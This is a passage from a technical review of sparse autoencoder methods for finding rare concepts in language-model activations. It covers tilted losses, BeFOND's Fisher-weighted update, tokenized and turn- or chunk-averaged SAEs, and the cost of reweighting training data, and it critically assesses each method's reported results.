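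The researchers separately tested whether rare concepts had gained latents, because good average prediction doesn't show this. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. They counted a token as covered if it was in the top ten for at least one latent. The SAE fine-tuned on retrieved text covered a clearly higher share of the rare tokens in physics papers than the one fine-tuned on OpenWebText, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms.

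This evidence is indirect because the test shows which tokens a latent promotes, not where it fires. A broad physics latent could promote a rare term without representing it specifically.

### The tilted loss

Even in text about physics, common physics terms dominate an average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore replace the average with a formula from *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020). If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ of $N$, the tilted loss is

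$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, as *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) explains. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the sample. Differentiating it shows how much each example contributes to the gradient:

$$\nabla\tilde{L}(t) = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}.$$

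Dictionary A might reconstruct a comma well (loss 0.1) and a disease name badly (0.5), while dictionary B might have a loss of 0.35 on both.

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss of A | Tilted loss of B | Weight of the disease name under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.300 | 0.350 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.350 | 88% |
| 500 | 0.499 | 0.350 | nearly 100% |

Dictionary A has the lower loss under the ordinary average, but a tilt of 5 is enough to give B the lower loss. A tilted loss can therefore change which dictionary is best, not just how fast training reaches it.

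With realistic frequencies, the tilt has to be larger. Suppose the comma context takes up 1% of positions and the disease name one position in a million, with the same losses as under A. Each class's total weight is proportional to its frequency times $e^{tL}$, so the two weights are equal when $e^{0.4t} = 10{,}000$, which gives a tilt of $t \approx 23$.

That calculation assumes a loss computed over the whole dataset. Muhamed and colleagues compute it within each batch, which limits the effect. An example has a weight of $1/N$ in an ordinary average over $N$ examples and at most 1 in a tilted one, so with batches of 4,096 positions, tilting can raise the influence of a rare case by a factor of at most 4,096. The disease name appears in only about one batch in 244, and in the other batches the loss gives more weight to other examples.

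### Rare tokens, broad latents and outliers

Muhamed and colleagues first tried the tilted loss on TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters that writes children's stories. A tilt of a billion lowered both the maximum error and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. The decoder directions were also more varied, with 40 principal components needed to explain their variance, compared with 21 for the SAE trained on the ordinary average. But this SAE had only 64 latents, with 16 active at a time, so the average latent was active a quarter of the time, which is too often to be specific to a rare concept.

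The researchers fine-tuned the Gemma SAE on physics text with tilts of 500 and a billion. Rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens that the tilted SAEs covered, and this share grew with the tilt. This doesn't show that the tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens, because the researchers scaled each SAE's total coverage to 1. An SAE that covered fewer common tokens and no more rare ones would show the same shift.

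The tilted SAEs also scored higher for interpretability, whereas specialised SAEs trained on the ordinary average did no better than the baseline. Muhamed and colleagues think that tilting leads to coarser latents, which are easier to describe. In their view, the SAE then covers more concepts but offers less precise control over each, which may not suit someone who wants a latent for one particular disease. Their formal argument for the interpretability gain isn't conclusive, because it assumes that tilting makes latents fire much less often on rare data.

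An example can also have a high loss for reasons other than rarity. Garbled text, an unusual number or a vector that follows no pattern may stay badly reconstructed however long training lasts. At a tilt of 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 below the worst in the batch gets less than 1% of the worst one's weight, so a single outlier can determine most of an update. The massive activations at first positions would be especially harmful because their squared errors can be very large. Anyone using a large tilt would have to remove or rescale these activations first.

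A negative $t$ gives the worst-reconstructed examples less weight, which is useful if they are noise. The right sign of $t$ therefore depends on whether those examples are worth learning, which the loss does not measure.

The published results give only limited evidence of how much this matters. The researchers warn that high tilts can cause numerical instability and slow convergence. On physics text, the tilted SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as the untilted SAE when 85 to 100 latents were active, but less well outside that range.

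### Removing gender from a classifier

A case study in the same paper tests whether specialised latents are useful, but it uses the ordinary average loss, so it doesn't test the effect of tilting. The task is to tell professors from nurses using their biographies. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can succeed on it by recognising gender. The test set has equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

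Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, then deleted up to 200 latents that most affected the classifier's use of gender. They compared general SAEs with SAEs fine-tuned on 8 million tokens retrieved from The Pile using five biographies. They repeated the test with dictionaries cut from 32,768 latents to 4,096. The worst-group score is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of gender and profession.

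| SAE | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without any deletions, the worst group scored 24.4%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%.

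The paper's main result is a gain of 12.5 percentage points at full width, but retraining the classifier reduces it to half a point. Much more of the gain remains after retraining with the smaller dictionaries, which suggests that specialisation helps most when the general SAE lacks relevant latents.

However, the link to rare concepts is weak. Many of the latents newly involved in the specialised SAE's classifications responded to gendered pronouns and names, and pronouns are among the most common words in English. The table also does not include an SAE fine-tuned on 8 million tokens of random text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

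### Dividing the update by the firing rate

Vafaii and colleagues proposed BeFOND to address a different problem, the slow learning of latents that rarely fire. BeFOND is an SAE without an encoder. Each latent is either present or absent, and BeFOND uses several rounds to estimate the probability that it is present. When one latent accounts for part of the vector, that part counts less as evidence for overlapping latents.

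The researchers illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. Each has a 29% probability when the evidence from the roof is neutral. If the roof is clearly wet, rain becomes the likely cause and the sprinkler's probability falls to 3%.

False alarms can easily outnumber true occurrences when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept present at 10% of positions mistakenly activates an overlapping latent for a rarer concept 1% of the time. These false alarms occur at 0.1% of positions. If the rarer concept is present at only 0.05% of positions, the false alarms are twice as common as the concept itself.

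Once BeFOND has estimated which latents are present, it updates the decoder. For a single latent with firing rate $\rho$, the ordinary gradient is $\rho(\phi - \phi^*)$, where $\phi$ is its current direction and $\phi^*$ the best one. BeFOND divides this by the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in $\phi$ would alter the distribution of activations that the model expects. The change matters only where the latent is present, so the Fisher information is proportional to the expected firing rate $\rho_p$. The update becomes

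$$\dot{\phi} = -\eta\,\frac{\rho}{\rho_p}\,(\phi - \phi^*).$$

If the expected rates are right, frequency cancels out, so rare and common latents learn equally fast. A latent whose expected rate is ten times too high learns ten times too slowly.

For a whole dictionary $\Phi$, matrices take the place of the two rates:

$$\dot{\Phi} = -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*)\,E\,E_p^{-1}.$$

$E$ records how often each latent and each pair of latents is present in the batch, according to the estimates. $E_p$ contains the corresponding expectations, which BeFOND takes from its beliefs before the last round of estimation.

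Vafaii and colleagues' rarity-compensation theorem applies when $E$ and $E_p$ are equal, which requires the firing rates to match for pairs of latents as well as for individual ones. It also assumes that the estimates stay fixed during the update. A second result relaxes the matching condition. If $E$ stays within 20% of $E_p$ in every direction, the error of the whole dictionary, weighted by $E_p$, still shrinks at no less than 80% of the intended rate, but the error of a single latent may not.

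$\Phi^*$ is the dictionary that best fits one batch, given the estimates of which latents are present, so neither result guarantees that it contains the true concepts. A latent that fires on the wrong inputs would therefore move quickly towards the wrong direction.

### SynthSAEBench with a latent for every concept

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created because comparisons on language models were too noisy to show which SAE designs were better. Some of the benchmark's artificial concepts tend to occur together, some are narrower versions of others, and the concepts' directions overlap. Researchers know where each concept occurs, so they can check both a latent's direction and when it fires.

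*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 of the 16,384 concepts and misses the rest. Vafaii and colleagues instead used 16,384 latents for their test of rare concepts, so a shortage of latents could not explain any missed concepts.

The table shows the average alignment between learned and true directions, and the F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the concepts. The retuned SAEs use methods to reduce dead latents, a falling learning rate and different sparsity targets.

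| Method | Alignment | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Repeated estimation with Adam | 0.78 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

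The figures are averages over three random seeds, except those for the retuned SAEs, which have one seed each. BeFOND scores best throughout, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the baseline. Its lead over Matryoshka on the rarest quarter falls from 0.55 to 0.11 after retuning.

Other studies also suggest that training settings strongly affect results on this benchmark. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a TopK SAE with 100 active latents explained 95% of the variance, and its average best similarity with the true directions was 0.83. A BatchTopK SAE with the same number of active latents explained 89% of the variance, but its average best similarity was only 0.49.

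It's harder to say how much of BeFOND's success comes from the Fisher update. The closest comparison in the table is repeated estimation with Adam, which also estimates latents in several rounds. It detects rare concepts far better than the original BatchTopK SAE, so better estimation probably accounts for part of BeFOND's gain. But it also differs from BeFOND in other settings, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to the Fisher update alone.

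In a separate ablation, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates. Two versions with ordinary gradients scored lower even after 100,000 updates. One of them kept BeFOND's method of estimating latents but changed the decoder update. This is good evidence that the Fisher update speeds up learning, although the researchers tuned each version separately.

### From synthetic concepts to Gemma

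A high score on SynthSAEBench shows that a method can recover concepts if activations have the structure built into the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the benchmark reproduces several familiar problems of language-model SAEs, including good reconstruction with poor latents. That makes it a useful test, but it can't establish whether a language model's concepts are separate directions, how many there are or how often each occurs.

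The concepts are also not very rare. Even the rarest appears in 0.05% of samples, 500 times as often as a concept that appears at one position in a million. A BeFOND batch of 2,048 samples contains the rarest concept about once on average, while the one-in-a-million concept would appear in about one batch in 490.

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND recognised concepts from single latents with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for both a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same number of tokens and a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion. On a test of whether one attribute can be changed without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827, the BatchTopK SAE 0.748 and Gemma Scope 0.756.

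These averages don't show whether BeFOND learned rarer concepts. The probing score covers 113 classification tasks without separating rare concepts from common ones. BeFOND benefited more from a wider dictionary than BatchTopK and Matryoshka did. Better coverage of rare concepts could explain this, but so could finer distinctions among common ones.

BeFOND uses less data but more computation. Its current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK for the same amount of training, so BatchTopK could process at least 600 million tokens in the time BeFOND takes to process 50 million.

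### Noise in the faster update

The Fisher update can amplify noise for a different reason than a tilted loss. It moves every latent the same fraction of the way towards the direction that best fits the current batch. For a rare latent, that direction may depend on a single occurrence, and so also on whatever else was in that vector.

Suppose each update covers 2% of the distance, which corresponds to the starting learning rate in BeFOND's main run. The learned direction is about as noisy as an average over 100 batches. Such an average includes about 100 occurrences of a concept that occurs once per batch and about 2,000 of one that occurs 20 times per batch. BeFOND lowers the learning rate over time, which extends the average over more batches and so reduces the noise.

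Batches without the concept could be a bigger problem. The latent may still have tiny probabilities of being present at many positions, and according to the formula, dividing them by an equally tiny firing rate can produce a full-sized update. BeFOND's scores are high, so this isn't a serious problem at the benchmark's frequencies, but it could matter more for concepts that are absent from hundreds of batches in a row.

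There is some evidence that better estimation can also fit noise. Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from what remains of the vector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it used the noise from overlapping directions to improve reconstruction without learning the true concepts. But it did well in the test with 16,384 latents, so the problem may be worse when the dictionary is too narrow.

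### Which shortage each method addresses

In the theorem, the ordinary gradient and the Fisher update lead to the same $\Phi^*$ at different speeds. A faster update therefore helps when an SAE has room for a rare concept and enough examples of it, but training ends too soon to learn it. If the dictionary is too narrow, the best solution still leaves out the concepts that contribute least to the loss. A tilted loss can change which solution is best by making it worthwhile to avoid a large error on a rare concept, even if errors on common concepts grow.

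Neither method adds examples. A disease name that occurs 500 times in 500 million positions still occurs 500 times, whatever its weight in the loss or the size of its updates. The retrieval step in specialised SAEs can add examples if the larger corpus contains more text about the disease.

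## Taking token identity out of what the dictionary must reconstruct

A latent for a common token ranks high because the token is frequent and because its identity accounts for much of the activation vector. Sampling and reweighting address the frequency. Researchers can instead reduce how much token information the dictionary must reconstruct, either by supplying that information separately or by averaging it out before training. This lowers $D_c$, the error that a token latent could remove.

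### A learned vector for every token

Dooms and Wilhelm, who found so many token latents in GPT-2's SAEs, propose a variant called a tokenized SAE. It keeps the usual encoder but adds a lookup table to the reconstruction, with one learned vector $V_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d + V_t .$$

The current token is known from the text, so no latent has to detect it.

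To see how much the table can take over, suppose that no latents fire. The squared error is then smallest when $b_d + V_t$ equals $\mu_t$, the mean activation at token $t$. With $\mu$ for the overall mean and $p_t$ for the token's frequency, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\sum_t p_t \lVert \mu_t - \mu \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_t p_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \mu_t \rVert^2 \,\big|\, t\big].$$

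The left-hand sum measures differences between tokens, which the table can remove entirely without using any latents. The right-hand sum measures differences between occurrences of the same token. A latent that fires equally on every "the" therefore becomes useless, but one for "the" in physics text can still lower the loss. Dooms and Wilhelm expect fewer latents of this kind, but they haven't tested this.

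### Initialisation and learning rate

Each table vector starts as a scaled copy of $A_t$, the activation that the model produces for the token alone, preceded only by the opening marker. The encoder starts as a scaled copy of the transposed decoder:

$$V_t = \alpha A_t, \qquad W_e = (1-\alpha)\,W_d^{\top}.$$

Both parts approximate the input, so $\alpha$ sets how much each contributes to the reconstruction. A value of 0.5 worked well in all the experiments. Starting from $A_t$ is particularly useful for rare tokens, because $A_t$ doesn't depend on how often the token occurs in the SAE's training text.

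A table vector receives an update only when its token occurs, so the table needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest multiplying the rate by L0, since each position updates L0 latents but only one table vector. That would compensate for the table's less frequent updates if the table and the dictionary were the same size. But GPT-2's table has 50,257 vectors and their dictionaries had 12,288 latents, so with 30 active latents, the average latent receives about 123 times as many updates as the average table vector. This may explain why even higher rates worked better. They recommend 0.01, up to 100 times the rate for the rest of the SAE. They didn't try setting each token's rate according to its frequency.

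### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Across GPT-2's layers, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. The table added only 3% to 5% to the training time, but it roughly tripled the size of the SAE.

For Pythia 1.4B, the researchers measured the added cross-entropy, which is the relative increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

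| Layer | Ordinary TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The benefit was smaller in the deeper layers. These SAEs also trained on only 70 million tokens, which the researchers say was too few. Stopping early favours whichever design learns faster, although they saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

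In a blind rating, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents per SAE for complexity, from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU SAEs. The public RES-JB SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, so weak baselines may explain much of the gain. They treat the scores as preliminary because they rated so few latents.

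An automated test also found more latents that needed longer context. But when the researchers categorised roughly the first 25 latents of a tokenized SAE, most of those they could interpret still tracked local patterns, such as "shown that" and "found that", or a number followed by "feet". Only one tracked an overall theme, film plots. The frequency argument predicts this, because common word pairs are among the most frequent patterns left once the table handles single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences.

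In the layer 8 comparison, a bug also kept the tokenized ReLU SAE's table at its initial values throughout training, so the results may understate what that variant can do. Dooms and Wilhelm report the same bug in their experiment with different dictionary widths. Tokenized SAEs also tended to have more dead latents, between 10% and 50% in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2, though the researchers did nothing to prevent them.

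A more basic objection, from a reader of their write-up, is that the table adds about 50,000 vectors, so a fair baseline would be an ordinary SAE with that many extra latents. In the closest available comparison, a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents beat an ordinary one with about 49,000, but the larger SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving. So it's unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the token and how much from having more vectors.

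### Averaging a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, remove token detail by changing the SAE's input. Their work came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program. For a conversational turn with $n$ tokens, they average the activation vectors and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

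Averaging over a turn multiplies a signal's length by $q$, the share of the turn's positions where the signal is present. A tone or topic that lasts the whole turn keeps its full length. The turns in this study had 168 tokens on average. In a turn of that length, a signal at a single position shrinks to 1/168 of its length, and its squared length shrinks to about 1/28,000 of its original value.

Averaging over a turn doesn't shrink the contribution of common words that much, since "the" may fill about 5% of positions in most turns. But if that share barely changes from turn to turn, "the" adds nearly the same vector to every average, and the decoder's constant offset can reconstruct that vector without any latent. Words that are unusually frequent in one turn, such as "neuron" in a biology answer, still stand out in that turn's average.

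Averaging also shrinks the signal from a rare concept mentioned only in passing. If a disease name appears at one position in a 1,000-token answer, its contribution to the average has a millionth of its original squared length. Averaging helps rare concepts only if they affect much of the turn, as an unusual persona would.

Averaging also changes how much weight each turn gets. In ordinary SAE training, a 1,000-token essay supplies 100 times as many examples as a 10-token reply. After averaging, each supplies one, so a token in the reply has 100 times the weight of a token in the essay. A concept's frequency is then the share of turns it appears in, rather than the share of token positions, which favours concepts found in short replies such as one-line refusals.

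Short turns may have even more influence than this suggests. An average over a few tokens keeps more of their individual detail, so it tends to lie farther from the overall mean and leave more error for the dictionary to reduce. The dictionary could therefore still use latents to represent the wording of short replies. Common kinds of turn also keep their advantage over rare ones.

### Telling turns apart and describing them

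Der and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 128 of them active at a time, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations over the assistant turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained the turn-averaged SAE with three passes over 1.58 million averages, and the per-token SAE on 266 million individual activations. To get one list of latents per turn from the per-token SAE, they took either the maximum or the sum of each latent's activations over the turn.

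In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read descriptions of a turn's active latents and tried to pick that turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with per-token latents ranked by their highest activation. Per-token descriptions often mention specific words, which make a turn easy to recognise.

Another test compared how completely each list described the turn. Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time according to Anthropic's June 2026 summary, and 79.7% of the time against the highest-activation list according to the full paper. The result depends on the judge, and the preference ranged from 51% to 84% in a check of four setups. The 51% came from a setup in which the researchers wrote the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a method they consider unreliable for this task.

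The test also suits turn-averaged latents because Sonnet compared each list with a summary that covered the turn's topic, tone, intent and 21 other aspects without quoting the text. The descriptions of turn-averaged latents came from whole turns, while those of per-token latents came from passages with individual tokens marked. When a numerical measure of text similarity replaced Sonnet's judgment, the turn-averaged list still scored highest, but only narrowly, at 0.663 against 0.647 for the better per-token list.

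In one example of what the method can add, the assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95. The per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged latent had the description "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". However, the researchers chose the example by hand, and a latent that detects this type of puzzle rather than the error could get the same description if the model usually gets such puzzles wrong.

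Firing rates are another reason to be careful with the descriptions. Claude described one latent as "Roleplaying as evil personas promising to fulfill harmful requests" based on its 25 strongest activations. The latent had a firing rate of 19.6% on held-out data, but very few turns in that data can have fit the description.

### Averaging chunks and predicting their neighbours

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, apply averaging to ordinary text. They take two adjacent chunks from the same document, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and run the language model on each separately. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's own average activation. Their Cross-Chunk SAE instead uses the average $\mu_A$ of one chunk to predict the average $\mu_B$ of its neighbour, and the reverse. Leaving out the auxiliary loss for dead latents, it minimises

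$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\Big].$$

A concept that continues across both chunks can lower this loss, but a detail of one chunk that doesn't help predict the other cannot, however common it is. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines the two tasks.

Each chunk counts once, so a token in a 32-token chunk has 16 times the weight of one in a 512-token chunk. Chunk length, unlike turn length, comes from the sampling procedure, so the weighting shouldn't systematically favour particular subjects.

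Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Their billion tokens from The Pile made about 5 million chunks. A subject that fills one position in a million would fill about five chunks of average length. Each chunk is a cleaner example than a single activation, but five is very few.

The researchers compared these SAEs with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, which also works on single tokens but encourages similar activations at adjacent positions. They sampled 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and gave a language model ten passages that strongly activated each latent. The model classified a latent as high-level if a shared meaning explained at least six of the passages and no surface pattern was enough. It classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents as high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK.

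A retrieval test used the latent activations of one chunk to find another chunk from the same document, with little shared wording, among 749 candidates. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the token-level SAEs. Cross-Chunk had an advantage because it is trained to predict chunks from the same document.

A comparison on scientific papers separates the effect of averaging from that of predicting a neighbour. For each paper, the researchers measured the share of the nearest papers, judged by latent activations, that came from the same field. This share was 66.6% for Mean-Chunk, 66.7% for BatchTopK and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, so averaging alone made no difference on this measure.

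The largest gain came in a test of backtracking, in which a passage describes someone revising a plan. When the researchers removed telltale words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level latents detected under 5%. The test put the token-level latents at a disadvantage because it removed the words they had fired on, but the researchers argue that real passages often lack such words too. On the original passages, Temporal had the highest recall across the five types of reasoning tested.

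These tests don't show whether chunk-level SAEs cover rarer concepts. A high-level latent can represent something as common as news reporting.

### What the designs give up

| Design | Position of a concept | Exact wording | Token-by-token circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized SAE | kept | kept, partly in the table | possible, but must include the table |
| Turn-averaged SAE | lost within the turn | mostly lost | replaced by links between turns |
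| Mean-Chunk SAE | lost within the chunk | partly kept in the average | not possible |
| Cross-Chunk SAE | lost within the chunk | kept where it helps predict the neighbour | not possible |

Circuit analysis traces how latents in one layer affect later latents and the model's output. It requires an SAE whose reconstruction can replace the activation at each position, which turn-averaged SAEs can't provide. When Der and colleagues applied theirs to single tokens, the squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, so outputting all zeros would have been more accurate. The per-token SAE's squared error was 0.16 times the squared length.

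They instead trace effects from turn to turn, which makes the graphs much smaller. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, they estimate about 5,000 candidate nodes across four layers rather than 128,000. But in tests on 300 conversations, turn-averaged latents accounted for less of the model's computation than per-token latents.

A nested SAE avoids some of these losses. All its latents together reconstruct individual tokens, while half of them must also reconstruct the turn's average on their own. Its per-token error was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for the ordinary SAE, and it accounted for more of the model's computation than either of the other two. But its latents did worse at describing turns, winning only 31.5% of the comparisons Sonnet judged, even with the better way of combining activations.

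### Explained or set aside

Tokenized SAEs keep the token information, but a table vector explains less than a good latent can. We know exactly when the SAE adds the vector for "Paris", but that vector may combine being a city, being French and being a capital. An ordinary dictionary could use the same latents for other cities, while the table stores a separate mixture for every name. A general latent for cities may even become less useful, because the table already reconstructs what city names have in common.

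For rare words, the table improves the reconstruction but doesn't give researchers a new concept to inspect. "Isotope" gets its own vector even if it occurs only a few times in the training text. But if the tokenizer splits a disease name into pieces, the table has a vector for each piece and none for the full name.

A reader of Dooms and Wilhelm's write-up argued that table vectors are useful in circuit analysis because they come already interpreted. If a later latent responds to one, it is responding only to the current token. But the reader also noted that similar tokens can have similar vectors, so a latent that responds to the vector for "9" may respond to numbers in general. Dooms and Wilhelm found that this overlap is common, with a median similarity of 0.89 between a vector and its nearest neighbour in the table.

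The table also takes the token from the text, not from the activation. If an experiment removes token information from the activation, the table adds it back to the reconstruction. A tokenized SAE's reconstruction scores therefore partly reflect information that its latents did not have to encode.

The latents can still respond to the token, because the encoder receives the full activation. The reader proposed subtracting the table vector before encoding as well. Dooms and Wilhelm had tried something similar, removing single-token directions from the encoder's input. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context, but with those directions removed, such latents tended not to fire directly on the words, which made them harder to interpret.

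## What reshaping the training data costs

Adding domain text, selecting positions and reweighting losses all replace the natural frequencies of contexts with frequencies that researchers choose. If the dictionary keeps the same width, using more latents for rare contexts leaves fewer for common ones.

### A fixed number of latents, divided differently

Suppose an SAE has 12,000 latents, each of which helps with either web text or medical text, and the error on each kind of text is 900 divided by its number of latents. This is Michaud and colleagues' formula with $\beta = 1$, so it is best to divide the latents in proportion to the square root of each kind's share of the training mix.

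| Training mix (web : medical) | Web latents | Medical latents | Web error | Medical error | Average error on 90:10 text | Average error on 50:50 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 50:50 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10:90 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

A balanced mix halves the medical error, but on text that is 90% web, the average error is a quarter higher than with the 90:10 mix. More generally, let $q_c$ be the share of text kind $c$ in the training mix and $p_c$ its share in the text on which people use the SAE. With $N$ latents, the average error is

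$$\frac{900}{N}\Big(\sum_c \sqrt{q_c}\Big)\Big(\sum_c \frac{p_c}{\sqrt{q_c}}\Big),$$

which is smallest when the two mixes are the same.

Small departures from that minimum raise the average error only slightly. Doubling the medical share from 10% to 20% cuts the medical error by a quarter, to 0.225, and raises the average error on 90:10 text by only 3%. Moving from there to a balanced mix cuts the medical error by another third but raises the average by a further 21%. The increases are probably smaller in practice, because some latents, such as those for commas, help with both kinds of text.

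In the Qwen experiment from *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), SAEs trained on chat text did worse on web text, and vice versa. The researchers had hoped that people could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but they now think this is much less likely. They suggest either training extremely wide SAEs on diverse data or finding efficient ways to adapt an SAE to a new domain. In the two-class example, doubling the width while keeping the 90:10 mix lowers the medical error to 0.15, as balancing does, and also lowers the web error to 0.05. Extra width helps less if $\beta$ is small.

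### Spare capacity on narrow data

In a comment on the post by Kissane and colleagues, a reader asked whether a dataset could be too narrow, for example if it contained only refusals. The reply was a guess that very narrow data might cause an inconvenient amount of feature splitting. With few concepts to learn, an SAE of the same width could use its spare latents for niche combinations of concepts, which would lower the sparsity penalty.

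Using one latent for a combination of features lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation vector for a refused request about weapons contains a refusal signal of strength 3 and a weapons signal of strength 4, in perpendicular directions. Two separate latents have a total activation of 7. One latent for refused weapons requests, pointing in the combined direction, has an activation of only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Under TopK, it also takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

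If a dictionary learns a latent that combines refusal with weapons requests, the general refusal latent doesn't activate on those requests, which is feature absorption. If every kind of refusal gets its own combined latent, the general one may disappear, and the concept has split. In a broad corpus, these combined latents compete for space in the dictionary with latents for concepts it still lacks. A corpus of refusals makes each combination more common and removes most of that competition.

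Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that the L1 penalty and TopK both favour these combinations when the reconstruction is equally good. That condition is strict, because a single latent has a fixed direction and can replace two others exactly only if their strengths always have the same ratio.

Their remedy adds a penalty that depends on a whole batch. If $z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ across the batch, and $j$ is the latent with the most similar decoder direction, the penalty for the pair is

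$$\rho_{ij}^2\big(\lVert z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert z_j\rVert_2\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 at 100 positions. One latent that fires at all of them has a norm of 10, while two latents that fire at 50 each have norms that add up to 14.1. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases.

In SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, this penalty reduced splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs showed even less splitting and absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. SAEs trained with the penalty also did best or nearly best on these measures when Jin and colleagues replaced OpenWebText with The Pile, and when they doubled the training data to a billion tokens. Both datasets are broad, though, so the experiments don't test what happens on a corpus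 of refusals. The researchers warn that the penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. A narrow corpus may contain many such concepts, so the penalty could do harm there.

Reducing the amount of training data is different from narrowing its range of subjects. Ghosh and colleagues shrank their training data at random, which kept its range of subjects, and the resulting SAEs often had less absorption than those trained on all 500 million positions. No one seems to have measured splitting while narrowing a corpus at a fixed SAE width, so the effect of narrowing on splitting is plausible but unproven.

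The reader suggested making the dictionary smaller, which would remove the spare capacity and save computation. Results on the bird photographs support this a little, since the match with labelled attributes peaked at only 256 or 512 latents.

### Latents that work on one dataset

A latent can also detect a concept well in the text used to find it but fail on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answerability, meaning whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. The researchers used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They looked for the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, and trained linear probes on the raw activations for the same examples.

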